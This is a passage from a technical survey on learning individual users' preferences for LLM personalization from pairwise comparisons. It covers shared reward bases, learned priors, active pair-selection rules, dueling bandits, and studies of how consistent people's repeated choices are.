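The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. With 60 simulated users who had planted preferences, a user's own vector predicted their choices about 40 points more accurately than another user's vector did. Planting two opposed groups in PRISM's real embeddings raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The failure on the original data suggests that stable personal tastes are weak there, or that they don't correspond to directions in this embedding. Some of the disagreement between people may also be noise.

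LoRe scored about 3 points below the pretrained reward model on Community Alignment. It fit 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of new ones. Bose and colleagues had published much higher accuracies, but *Reward Basis Decomposition* traces them to a bug in the released code. The code formatted the chosen reply as plain text and the rejected reply as a bracketed list, so a model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

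*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports a more favourable result for personalization. Its method, VRF, represents each user by a Gaussian distribution instead of a point and makes less extreme predictions when the basis directions disagree about a pair. VRF reached 61.8% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for a model without personalization and 60.0% for LoRe. But when VRF used the ordinary log loss, its accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the model without personalization. Much of its 1.7-point gain over that model may therefore come from more cautious training rather than from personalization.

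### How many comparisons a shared basis needs

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, study the version with a fixed list of items, where each user and each item has r unknown numbers. With d₁ users and d₂ items, there are r(d₁ + d₂) unknowns, or r(1 + d₂/d₁) per user. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, r(1 + d₂/d₁) comparisons per user are necessary and sufficient to predict everyone's choices almost as well as possible.

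For 10,000 users, 10,000 items and r = 5, the formula gives 10 comparisons per user. The upper bound also has a squared logarithm, which raises this to about 980, ignoring an unspecified constant. The corresponding formula for a user modelled alone gives about 460,000.

Counting unknowns the same way for d features and n users gives K(1 + d/n) per user, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't cover that case. With K = 8 and 4,096 features, each user has about 41 unknowns when there are 1,000 users and 8.3 when there are 100,000. Once V is accurate, a new user has only K unknowns, however many features there are.

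Park and colleagues' theorem concerns a convex problem that is too large for most services because it has one variable for every combination of user and item. In practice, systems learn the short user and item vectors directly. *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data* (Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser, 2025) proves that gradient descent also works for this non-convex problem. Close to the true solution, the loss curves upward in every direction that affects predictions, so the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The total number of comparisons must be of order n r² log n, where n is now the number of users plus the number of items.

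The proof generously assumes that the algorithm starts close to the true solution and observes the exact choice probability for each pair instead of a yes or no. The theorem also has a constant of ten million. In simulations with up to 2,000 users and 3,000 items, Sankagiri and colleagues replaced that constant with ½ or less and found that the starting point mattered little. But these simulations also used exact probabilities, so it is still unknown how many noisy choices gradient descent needs.

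### When users are too alike

Learning a basis also requires users whose preferences vary along each of its directions. If everyone gives almost no weight to some direction, their choices barely reveal how that direction depends on an option's features, so predictions will be poor for a new user who cares about it.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) states this as an exact condition. The system learns the basis and the users' coordinates together, from choices between replies that it samples with a bias towards high estimated utility. The users' coordinates must cover every direction of the basis that could change which reply is best. Regret is how much less utility the system's top-ranked reply gives a user than the best reply would. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit forever. Otherwise, the worst-case total regret of every learner in a broad class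 grows at least like log T over T rounds.

Diversity is thus necessary and sufficient for bounded regret, but bounded regret is a stricter standard than useful personalization. Logarithmic regret grows slowly (the logarithm of a million is about 14), so a system can serve its users well without meeting the diversity condition. The theorem also assumes a finite set of returning users and a minimum utility gap between the best and second-best replies. The assumption of a minimum gap is doubtful for chatbots, since many pairs of replies are nearly tied. Kang tests the theory only on simulated users. In the online test, regret levelled off as predicted, but ten users interacted with the system over 400,000 rounds. At 40,000 rounds per user, the result has little bearing on someone who answers 20 questions.

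### Starting from a learned prior

A shared basis restricts a user's vector to a few directions, while a prior only makes other vectors less likely, so the user's answers can eventually outweigh the prior. If earlier users' vectors have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the system can add the penalty ½(θ − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − m) to the log loss of the new user's answers. Ordinary shrinkage is the special case with m = 0 and equal, uncorrelated variances. A shared basis is the limiting case in which the variance outside K directions goes to zero.

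The second-order update needs little change to use this prior. It starts from the estimate m and the matrix Σ⁻¹, and the first answer moves the estimate by approximately

(y − p)Σx / (1 + p(1 − p)xᵀΣx).

The estimate moves along Σx rather than x, so a choice that reveals a user's taste for one feature can also change the estimated weights on correlated features. Suppose that among earlier users, the weights on examples and length have means of zero, standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively, and a correlation of −0.8. Then the same pick as before, with x = (0, −2), moves the estimate from zero to (0.32, −0.20). The designer doesn't have to choose a step size, because Σ sets it.

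A prior is useful even without correlations. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated a prior from 115,396 votes on Arena. Most of these votes can't be linked to other votes by the same person, so the estimate describes how much tastes vary without describing any particular person. Unlinked votes can reveal this variation because disagreement about a feature acts like extra noise when two replies differ on it, which makes the votes less responsive to the replies' other differences.

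The covariance matrix is diagonal, so the system learns nothing about a user's preference for tables from a choice about length. The standard deviation of users' weights is 1.5 for links, 0.99 for emoji and close to zero for headers, so the system adjusts quickly on links and hardly at all on headers. For an average user, adding a table raises a reply's chance of being chosen from 50% to 54%, yet an estimated 42% of users prefer the reply without one.

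Fradkin and colleagues simulated 200 users to see how fast a platform could learn such tastes. In each round, a user chose between two replies to a new prompt or rejected both, and the platform updated its estimate of that user's tastes. On separate test prompts, the platform used the estimate to pick the best of ten models' replies. Serving the average user's favourite leaves a utility gap compared with knowing the user's tastes exactly, and the table gives the share of that gap the platform closed. It also shows how often users are predicted to prefer the platform's reply to one from a fixed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

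| Knowledge of the user | Share of the gap closed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 0% | 53% |
| 10 comparisons | 29% | not given |
| 40 comparisons | 58% | 60% |
| Tastes known exactly | 100% | 65% |

These figures are probably optimistic for real users. The simulated tastes come from the same distribution that the platform uses as its prior, and they never change. The votes rarely include one person's choices on different occasions, so part of the estimated variation between people may be variation within each person, which a platform couldn't learn from past choices. The platform also generates ten replies to every prompt. When it had to pick a model for each user before seeing any replies, tastes learned from ten choices gave a win rate of only 51%.

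### CODuel and TutorDuel

A new service has no earlier users to estimate a prior from. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* studies this situation with a method called CODuel and a benchmark called TutorDuel. In TutorDuel, students arrive one after another, ask 24 questions each and never return. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proof or worked examples, and the student chooses between the two resulting answers. CODuel learns about the population only from the sessions it has run.

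The seven features are an indicator for each style and a score for how well the style suits the question. After each session, CODuel refits a prior to all completed sessions. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians, each describing a recurring pattern of tastes, plus one broad component for students unlike any seen before. During a session, every choice updates the estimate within each component and the components' relative weights. CODuel also learns from completed sessions how to correct the suitability scores, and it chooses pairs partly for how informative the answers will be.

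A language model simulates the students' choices. Two of the researchers also guessed which answer the described student would prefer in each of 204 pairs. The model's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The simulation is therefore about as good as one person's guess about a fictional student, but it doesn't test what real students choose.

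The benchmark measures how much utility both displayed answers lose relative to the student's best option. Some loss is unavoidable because the two styles must differ, so the benchmark subtracts that amount and calls the remainder excess regret. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced excess regret compared with showing random pairs, for three groups of 350 student sessions. The first group uses eight handwritten profiles, the second combines traits such as preferred tone and length, and the third adds personal quirks such as a dislike of numbered lists.

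| Method | Handwritten profiles | Combined traits | With quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed pair for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| CoLSTIM, which learns each student alone | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| COLDB, which groups similar students | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| HierTS, which learns the population's mean | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel without other students' data | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
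| Best fixed vector for each student, known in advance | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Other students' choices account for most of CODuel's lead. Removing the prior learned from those choices, while keeping the corrected scores, raised excess regret by 29% to 31%. The benefit grew as more students arrived. CODuel's excess regret per student was 14% to 16% lower than that of the version that learns each student separately in the first quarter of arrivals, and 27% to 31% lower in the last quarter. This benefit is an average over students, and not every profile shared in it.

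On the students used for development, a single Gaussian with a learned covariance did as well as the mixture. But a single narrow Gaussian, which treats everyone as nearly the same, raised excess regret by 16%. HierTS has a similar weakness. It learns the population's centre but not the shape of the variation around it, and on the handwritten profiles it did worse than the methods that ignored other students.

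CODuel has a safeguard against misleading priors. Before each choice, it makes one prediction with the learned prior and another from the current student's answers alone. It uses the prior to select pairs only if the prior's predictions have been better on average in completed sessions. Two controls tested this safeguard on populations without shared structure. One drew numerical preference vectors with no common pattern, and the other shuffled the style labels separately for each simulated student. In both, CODuel's excess regret was within 1% of that of the version without other students' data. Removing the safeguard raised CODuel's excess regret by 13% in the first control and made no clear difference in the second.

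Other users' data helps a great deal in TutorDuel and in Fradkin and colleagues' study, where users have stable tastes by construction. It helps much less on the human choices in PRISM and Community Alignment, where the measured gain from personal coordinates ranged from nothing to about two points. The tutoring test may simply be easier, because it uses seven features chosen to describe teaching style, while PRISM's embedding has 4,096. A trial in which real people answer 24 related questions would help settle this, but none of these studies included one.

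### Users outside the basis

An estimate restricted to the basis can't learn the part of a user's vector that lies outside it, however many answers the user gives. If half of the squared length of θ is outside and options vary equally in all directions, the estimate can rank at most 75% of new pairs as θ does. If a tenth is outside, the limit is 90%. A basis therefore helps most in the first few dozen answers. After that, it can make the estimate less accurate for a user with unusual tastes.

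LoRe excludes even more users because it restricts the coordinates. With one column, it assumes that everyone has the same tastes, so it can't represent a user who dislikes what the others like. On simulated users with opposed tastes, LoRe with one column correctly predicted 51% of choices, while *Reward Basis Decomposition* reached 89% by allowing a negative coordinate. LoRe needed a second column to match that accuracy.

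One remedy is to write θ = Vw + r and learn the remainder r as well, shrinking r much more strongly than w. The estimate then moves mostly within the basis at first and leaves it if the answers keep disagreeing with it. This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with a small variance outside the basis. CODuel's broad component has a similar purpose. Its prior weight is at least 20/(20 + n) after n sessions, which is about 5% after 350. The safeguard that compares predictions is no substitute, because it uses the average over past students, and a prior that passes it may still be wrong for the current student.

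### One vector fitted to everyone

The simplest way to use other people's choices is to pool them, fit a single vector by logistic regression, and use it as the starting estimate for every new user. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this vector generally isn't the population's average taste.

The pooled fit θ̂ makes the average gradient zero, so the average of σ(θ̂·x)x over pairs equals the average of σ(θ_u·x)x over pairs and users. If the difference vectors are Gaussian with mean zero, integration by parts shows that θ̂ points in the same direction as the average of c_uθ_u, where c_u is user u's average value of p(1 − p). Users with strong preferences make predictable choices, so their c_u is small and their vectors get less weight in the average.

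Suppose half the users have the vector (1, 0) and half have (0, 4), and each feature difference has variance 1. The average vector is (0.5, 2), so its second weight is four times the first. The values of c_u are about 0.207 and 0.091, respectively, so the second weight in the pooled fit is only about 1.8 times the first. Aouad and colleagues write that the fit ignores users with extremely strong preferences. For Gaussian pairs, though, their formula implies that a user's influence levels off rather than vanishing as the vector gets longer.

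The pooled fit can even reverse the sign of the average preference. Suppose 70% of users prefer option A to option B by 1 unit of utility, while 30% prefer B by 10 units. On average, A is worse by 2.3 units. But the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher pooled score.

Aouad and colleagues propose choosing the vector that disagrees with the fewest recorded choices, instead of the one with the lowest log loss. If tastes are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the majority in each pair chooses the option with the higher average utility, so with enough data this vector has the right direction. On simulated personas modelled on real people, the angle between the estimate and the true average fell from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%.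 The method doesn't fix the example with options A and B, where tastes are not symmetric and the majority of choices also favours A. Like the Preference Perceptron, it also can't give choice probabilities.

How much this error matters depends on how the vector is used. The pooled fit is the best single vector for predicting a new user's first choice, because it minimizes the expected log loss for a randomly chosen person. But it is unsuitable for choosing one option on everybody's behalf, and it is a biased centre for a prior. Fradkin and colleagues avoid the bias by fitting the whole distribution of tastes and averaging the choice probabilities over it. CODuel fits the centre of each mixture component with a weighted pooled regression, so it has the same bias within each component, though the bias is small when the students in a component have similar vectors.

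## Which pairs should the system show?

Other users' choices can provide a good starting estimate of a new user's preferences, but refining it requires the user's own answers, and the system often chooses which pairs to show. Each answer adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information matrix, where p is the probability that the user picks the first item and x is the difference between the two items' feature vectors. A useful pair therefore has an uncertain outcome and differs in a direction that earlier answers revealed little about.

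### Three candidate pairs

Suppose another user of the spreadsheet assistant likes worked examples and doesn't care about length. The system's estimate is (2, 0). Most earlier pairs differed in length, so the information matrix is diagonal, with 10 for the weight on examples and 100 for the weight on length. The standard errors of the two weights are 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 and 1/√100 = 0.10. The system can now show one of three pairs.

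| First answer compared with the second | x | Choice probability | Information added | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer | (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.250 on length | 1,002.5 |
| One more example | (1, 0) | 0.881 | 0.105 on examples | 1,010.5 |
| Four more examples | (4, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.005 on examples | 1,000.5 |

The last column gives the determinant of the information matrix, which was 10 × 100 = 1,000 before the question. The plausible values of θ form an ellipse around the estimate, and the area of the ellipse shrinks as the determinant grows. The pair with one more example is the best of the three, even though the system can already predict the answer 88% of the time. The pair that differs in length adds more information, but about a weight that the system has already estimated precisely. The pair with four more examples adds little information because the answer is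 almost certain.

If M is the information matrix so far, an answer about a pair multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + p(1 − p)s², where s² = xᵀM⁻¹x and s is the standard error of the estimated utility gap for that pair.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A simpler rule is to show the pair whose predicted probability is nearest to one half. In the example, this rule picks the pair that differs in length, and it will probably keep picking such pairs. Since the user doesn't care about length, the system couldn't predict the answer better than chance even if it knew θ exactly. A hundred such questions would lower the standard error of the length weight from 0.10 to 0.09 and give no information about the example weight, whereas a hundred questions about one extra example would lower the example weight's standard error from 0.32 to 0.22.

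The rule fails because it mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If the system averages over all the values of θ that are still plausible, the variance of the next answer splits into two parts:

Var(y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The first part comes from uncertainty about θ, and further answers reduce it. The second is noise in the answer itself, which would remain even if the system knew θ. When s is small, the predicted probability has a standard deviation of about p(1 − p)s, so the first part is a share p(1 − p)s² of the total variance. This share, which also appears in the determinant, is 0.25% for the tie and 1.05% for the pair with one more example.

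A system should ask more questions about near-ties when its goal is to find the better option in every pair, because close pairs take more comparisons to settle. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) has this goal and samples each pair in proportion to p(1 − p). But a system that estimates one user's vector gains little from settling a true tie, since the user is equally happy with either option.

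### Rules for choosing a pair

Optimal experimental design offers several ways to reduce the information matrix to a single number. A D-design maximizes its determinant. An A-design minimizes the sum of the weights' squared standard errors. A V-design minimizes the squared errors of the predictions the system will need. In the example, the D- and A-designs both choose the pair in which one answer has one more example than the other. But if all future answers have the same number of examples, a V-design chooses the pair that differs in length, because only the weight on length will matter.

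Another rule, often called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The expected gain is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if θ were known. For the tie, both terms are almost exactly one bit, so the gain is about 0.002 bits, compared with about 0.008 bits for the pair with one more example. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses this rule to learn one person's priorities, because a fixed list of questions might happen to favour one way of answering over another.

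Ranking pairs by expected gain is nearly the same as ranking them by the determinant when the estimate is already fairly precise, but the two rankings can disagree early on. Suppose an estimated gap is 6 with a standard error of 5. A gap of exactly 6 gives a probability of 0.998, and the determinant rule then implies a gain of only 0.04 bits. Averaged over the plausible gaps, the probability is about 0.87 and the expected gain is about 0.37 bits. The system should therefore average over θ for the first few questions.

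Computing that average for every possible pair takes time. Canal, Massimino and colleagues propose a shortcut in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, for a related model in which the user is a point in space and prefers nearby items. They show that when both answers are equally likely, a lower bound on the gain rises with the remaining variance in the direction the question tests. Their rule picks a question with equally likely answers in the direction of greatest variance, which avoids asking about pairs the system already knows the user likes about equally. In simulations with 40 questions about food items, the rule did about as well as maximizing the gain directly and much better than choosing questions at random.

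A selection rule can also use a prior learned from other users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a rule that scores each question by how much the answer would reveal about the structure connecting all of a user's preferences, rather than by how uncertain the answer is.

*Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules on the logistic model. The paper's own rule, GURO, maximizes p(1 − p)s, the standard deviation of the predicted probability, which gives close pairs more weight than the determinant rule does. The task was to order 200 chest X-rays by apparent age, using 35 features and simulated answers. The table shows the percentage of image pairs left in the wrong order.

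| Rule | 35 answers | 200 answers | About 1,060 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Expected information gain | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Largest s, ignoring p(1 − p) | 19 | 15 | 8 |
| GURO | 16 | 9 | 4 |

Random selection is hard to beat here. Choosing pairs by s alone, ignoring p(1 − p), did worse than random selection once the system had 200 answers, probably because pairs with large s often have obvious answers. Expected information gain helped at first but then fell behind random selection. Bergström and colleagues attribute this to the method avoiding noisy comparisons, which a full ordering needs in order to settle the close pairs.

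They also replayed human judgments of which of two actors looked older. With a model based only on image features, the rule for choosing pairs had a modest effect, and accuracy soon stopped improving because the features were too poor, which choosing better pairs can't fix. Pair selection also had only a small effect on accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments with chatbot replies.

All these rules except random selection need an information matrix or some other record of uncertainty, which the plain gradient update doesn't keep. Better pairs also help less when the step size is constant, because they bring the estimate to its steady error sooner but don't lower that error.

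### PReF and its user study

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* applies these ideas to chatbots in a method called PReF. After each answer from a new user, PReF updates the user's coefficients on the base reward functions and creates the next pair:

1. Refit the coefficients to all the user's answers, with a shrinkage penalty.
2. Compute the information matrix at the new estimate and add the penalty's contribution.
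3. Find the direction of length 1 in which the coefficients are least certain. This is the eigenvector of the inverse matrix with the largest eigenvalue.
4. Generate one reply whose features are half this vector and another whose features are minus half of it, so that their difference is the whole vector.

Like the rule that did badly on the X-rays, this rule maximizes s and leaves out the factor p(1 − p). But the length of the difference is fixed, which makes it harder for the rule to choose pairs with extreme gaps. In the example above, it would choose one more example, not four. The last step is harder in practice than in theory because a language model can only approximate the requested features.

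In an offline test, PReF needed 15 answers to reach an accuracy that took more than 40 with random pairs. Language models supplied most of the preferences in the offline data.

In the user study, 28 volunteers each compared two replies to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned each volunteer's preferences from their first 15 choices. For the other 15 prompts, the volunteer chose between a reply from GPT-4o and a version of it personalized for them. The volunteers didn't know that the study had two parts. They chose the personalized reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

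This is good evidence that a few answers can produce replies that people prefer, though some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone likes. The study had no group that answered randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed.

### Designing all the questions in advance

PReF chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* plans its questions before the user answers any. Its method, ED-PBRL, builds prompts for an image generator from a vocabulary of about 5,000 words and phrases. It learns four strategies for building prompts, chosen so that comparisons between the images they lead to are informative on average. Planning over strategies turns an otherwise intractable search into a concave maximization problem, which takes about 10 minutes to solve on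 one A100 GPU.

The information matrix depends on the choice probabilities, which depend on the unknown θ, so ED-PBRL assumes that each of the K options is equally likely to win. For two options, the information in an answer is then ¼xxᵀ. Before any answers, the choice probability p does average one half, but p(1 − p) averages less than ¼, so the approximation overestimates the information from pairs with large gaps. A variant re-plans after each batch of answers and can use estimated probabilities instead.

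In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini simulated a user with a preferred visual style and repeatedly chose one of four images. After 50 rounds of six questions, or 300 choices, the vector learned from ED-PBRL's questions correctly predicted 60.4% of held-out choices, compared with 51.1% for a vector learned from random questions and 25% for guessing. ED-PBRL did better than random questions on seven of the ten styles, with a gain of 28 points on cyberpunk. It did worse on forest, landscape and noir, by 23, 11 and 4 points. Because the results vary so much between styles, the average gain of 9.4 points has a standard error of about 5 and could be due to chance.

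The two accuracies were also measured on different sets of images, because each method was trained and tested on questions from its own 60 rounds. ED-PBRL deliberately produces varied images, and choices between them may be easier to predict. A separate test avoided this problem by scoring both methods on pairs from held-out vocabulary. ED-PBRL again needed fewer questions than random selection, but the simulated users followed the linear model exactly.

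### When a question is also the service

So far, this section has treated every question as equally burdensome to the user. That suits a setup questionnaire, but an assistant that shows two replies to a real request is also trying to help the user. If it includes one reply only to learn from the choice, the user has to read a worse reply.

The usual measure of this loss is regret over displayed pairs. If u* is the highest utility available for a request and the system shows options with utilities u₁ and u₂, the average regret is u* − (u₁ + u₂)/2. Weak regret counts only the better option, u* − max(u₁, u₂), and strong regret counts only the worse one, u* − min(u₁, u₂). *A Survey of Preference-based Online Learning with Bandit Algorithms* (Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, 2014) describes all three. If the original spreadsheet user sees replies with utilities 1.5 and −0.5, and 1.5 is the highest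 available, the average regret is 1, the weak regret is 0 and the strong regret is 2. Weak regret makes sense if the user can discard the worse reply at a glance, and average regret makes sense if reading both takes effort.

If one option is clearly best, average regret is zero only when the system shows that option twice, but then the difference vector is zero and the system learns nothing. With weak regret, the system can show its best guess beside a more experimental option. For example, the platform simulated by Fradkin and colleagues pairs the reply the user is predicted to like most with one from another model chosen at random.

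How much the system should explore depends on how many requests it will serve. Suppose each exploratory question reduces utility by one unit, and after n questions the system loses 10/n units on every later request because its estimate is imperfect. Over T requests, the total loss is about n + 10T/n, which is smallest when n = √(10T). The system should therefore ask 100 exploratory questions if it will serve 1,000 requests, and about 32 if it will serve 100. The total loss then grows like √T, so the loss per request falls as the user stays longer. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier note that methods which explore first and then commit need to know T in advance. A service rarely knows how long a user will stay, so most later methods explore and serve at the same time.

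### Dueling bandits

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it chooses. In a dueling bandit problem, it chooses two and learns which one won. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, introduced the problem for search engines, where clicks on a mixture of two rankings can show which ranking a user prefers. Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, keeps a vector w of ranking weights and repeats three steps:

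1. Choose a random direction v of length 1 and form a second vector, w′ = w + δv.
2. Compare the rankings that the two vectors produce.
3. If w′ wins, move w to w + γv. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

If either vector leaves the allowed region, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Directions that improve the ranking win slightly more often than directions that worsen it, so on average w moves toward better rankings. The exploration step δ controls how different the second ranking is. A larger δ makes the better ranking easier to identify but shows the user a worse alternative. The exploitation step γ has the same role as η in the logistic update.

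The algorithm doesn't use the features of the displayed options or assume linear utility, but it learns slowly because most random directions in a large space are nearly unrelated to the best one. Yue and Joachims measure regret by how often users would prefer the best vector's ranking to the two displayed ones. They prove that total regret over T comparisons grows at most like T^(3/4), so halving the guaranteed regret per comparison takes 16 times as many comparisons. In simulations with 50 weights, average regret ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the problem and on δ, while a randomly chosen vector has a regret of about 1. The method is therefore better suited to a search engine that pools millions of clicks than to a single user.

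Contextual dueling bandits use the options' features and the linear utility model, so one answer also gives information about other options. Saha's rule in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* first removes every option that is clearly worse than some other option, given the uncertainty in the estimate. It then shows the pair with the largest s among the remaining options. The rule explores widely at first because almost every option remains. Once only good options remain, exploring does the user little harm. The rule's regret grows at most like d√T, up to logarithmic factors. A more complicated version reaches √(dT), which Saha proves is the best possible order, but the simpler rule often works better in practice.

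*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) presents CoLSTIM, an algorithm that chooses the two options one after the other. It adds random noise to each option's estimated utility, in proportion to the estimate's uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest total. The second option is the one with the largest estimated advantage over the first plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. In simulations with 50 options and 10 features, CoLSTIM had much lower average regret than Saha's simpler rule, which did only slightly better than random pairs. However, Bengs and colleagues had to set that rule's parameters themselves because Saha's paper doesn't report them.

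These simulations used the plain stochastic gradient update with a constant step of ½. Regret was about the same as with refitting, and each choice took less time, but the proofs cover only refitting. Bengs and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, worst-case weak regret grows at least like √(dT). This is the same order as for average regret, so counting only the better option in each pair doesn't improve the worst-case growth rate.

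The most recent of these algorithms, from *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), chooses both options together. It maximizes the sum of their estimated utilities plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. The bonus is zero for two identical options, which discourages showing the same option twice while the system is still uncertain. The main term of the regret bound depends on the curvature p(1 − p) at the best choice, and the worst-case constant κ appears only in a smaller term. As the displayed options improve, their utilities get closer, so p approaches ½ and p(1 − p) approaches its maximum of ¼. Showing the user good options therefore also avoids the nearly certain answers that cause the exponential constants.

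A system can serve a user well without learning θ accurately. Once it shows only good options, it learns little about how the user ranks the rest. In Bergström and colleagues' X-ray test, CoLSTIM left 9% of pairs in the wrong order after about 1,060 answers, compared with 5% when pairs were chosen at random. The right balance between showing good options and learning θ depends on how long the user will stay. CODuel, the tutoring method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, accepts a worse pair now if the answer should reduce regret over the rest of the session.

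### What adaptive selection does to error estimates

The log loss and the Bayesian posterior stay valid when the system chooses pairs based on earlier answers, because the choice probability for a given pair is still σ(θ·x).

Simple averages can become biased when earlier results determine which options the system shows again. Suppose a user picks a certain option half the time, and the system shows it a second time only if it won the first comparison. Half the time it loses the first comparison and has a win rate of 0. A quarter of the time it wins twice and has a win rate of 1, and in the remaining quarter it wins once and loses once, for a rate of ½. The average recorded win rate is 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5, because an option that loses first is never shown again and its low rate is never corrected. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier note that the number of comparisons depends on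 the data, and give this as a reason to be careful with win rates.

Adaptive selection can also make standard errors from the information matrix unreliable. The usual formula treats the difference vectors as fixed, so that errors in different answers are independent and tend to cancel. Under adaptive selection, chance errors in early answers influence which vectors come later. With d features, the general confidence bound that Saha uses for adaptively chosen pairs is about √d times as wide as the bound for independent answers, or about 4.5 times as wide with 20 features. This wider bound is a worst-case guarantee, and actual errors are often much smaller, but a nominal 95% interval may not contain the true gap 95% of the time.

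Saha's more complicated algorithm recovers the narrower bound by sorting the answers into stages, so that the answers used for each estimate are independent given their pairs. Planning all the questions in advance, as ED-PBRL does, also avoids the problem, but then the system can't adapt its questions to what it learns about the user.

Accuracy on the selected pairs is misleading too, because a rule that favors uncertain outcomes selects unusually hard questions. The system will predict those answers less well than the answers to ordinary pairs. The simplest remedy is to show a few randomly chosen pairs from the system's normal traffic and use them only for testing. With 30 such pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is still about 8 percentage points at an accuracy of 75%, and the answers are not used to improve the estimate of the preference vector.

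## How consistent are people's choices?

If a system predicts only 70% of a user's choices on randomly chosen test pairs, the estimate of θ may be poor, or the user may be inconsistent. Showing the user the same pair twice tests this directly. If the two answers are independent and the user picks the first option with probability p each time, the answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the curvature factor. This reversal rate is 50% for a tie, 21% at a utility gap of 2 and 3.5% at a gap of 4. It also limits how accurately any model can predict the user's choices.

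Only asking the same person the same question again directly measures their choice noise. Some researchers instead compare one person's judgments of similar items, which may differ because the items do, or two people's judgments of the same item, which may differ because their tastes do. The agreement between the two researchers in the TutorDuel check, for example, doesn't measure how often either would have repeated their own guess.

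Asking people the same question twice can give a misleading measure of their consistency. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) lists three conditions for a fair test: nothing relevant changes between the two answers, people don't remember their first answer, and those who drop out before the second are as stable as those who stay. The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because people may repeat an answer from memory after a few minutes, while a lasting change of taste looks like noise after a few months.

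### Repeated choices between gambles

Most experiments on repeated choice use gambles, because the experimenter can describe them exactly and pay out on one of the choices. Amos Tversky published an experiment in 1969 in which people saw each of 10 pairs of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports that a large fraction of these people gave different answers to the same question. In a 1994 experiment, John Hey and Chris Orme asked each question twice and treated reversed answers as noise around a stable utility. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) review this literature in *Noise in Cognition* and estimate that people reverse their choices about 25% of the time when two gambles have similar expected values.

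Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students ten pairs of lotteries, with prizes in tokens worth five cents each. Some pairs were easy, such as the choice between 85 tokens for certain and an equal chance of 12, 14, 16 or 96. Others were hard, such as the choice between a lottery that usually pays 38 tokens but sometimes pays 77 and one with an even chance of paying 16 or 94. Each pair appeared three times in identical form, far apart and without warning that it would repeat.

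In this part of the experiment, 90% of the students were inconsistent at least once. This overstates how unreliable they were, because each student had ten pairs on which to be inconsistent. On each hard pair, 39% to 51% of students did not give the same answer all three times. If a student's answers are independent and p is the probability of choosing a given option, three answers fail to match with probability 3p(1 − p) and two with probability 2p(1 − p), so these figures correspond to reversal rates of 26% to 34% for two answers. On the easy pairs, at most 3% of students were inconsistent.

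People become more consistent with practice. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) showed people 50 pairs of gambles four times each in one session. After inattentive participants and three pairs with an obvious answer were removed, the remaining 155 people made the same choice in 80.7% of comparisons between two showings of the same pair. In a second experiment, 28 people saw another set of gambles 12 times each over three days and made the same choice 76.0% of the time. Consistency rose during both experiments. Hey (2001) used an expanded version of the first set of gambles and found 89.8% consistency, but compared only neighbouring rounds, which tend to agree more.

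This practice didn't make the choices better. In the first experiment, participants picked the gamble with the higher expected value less often as the session went on, and increasingly picked the one with the lower chance of the worst outcome. They seem to have settled on a simple rule.

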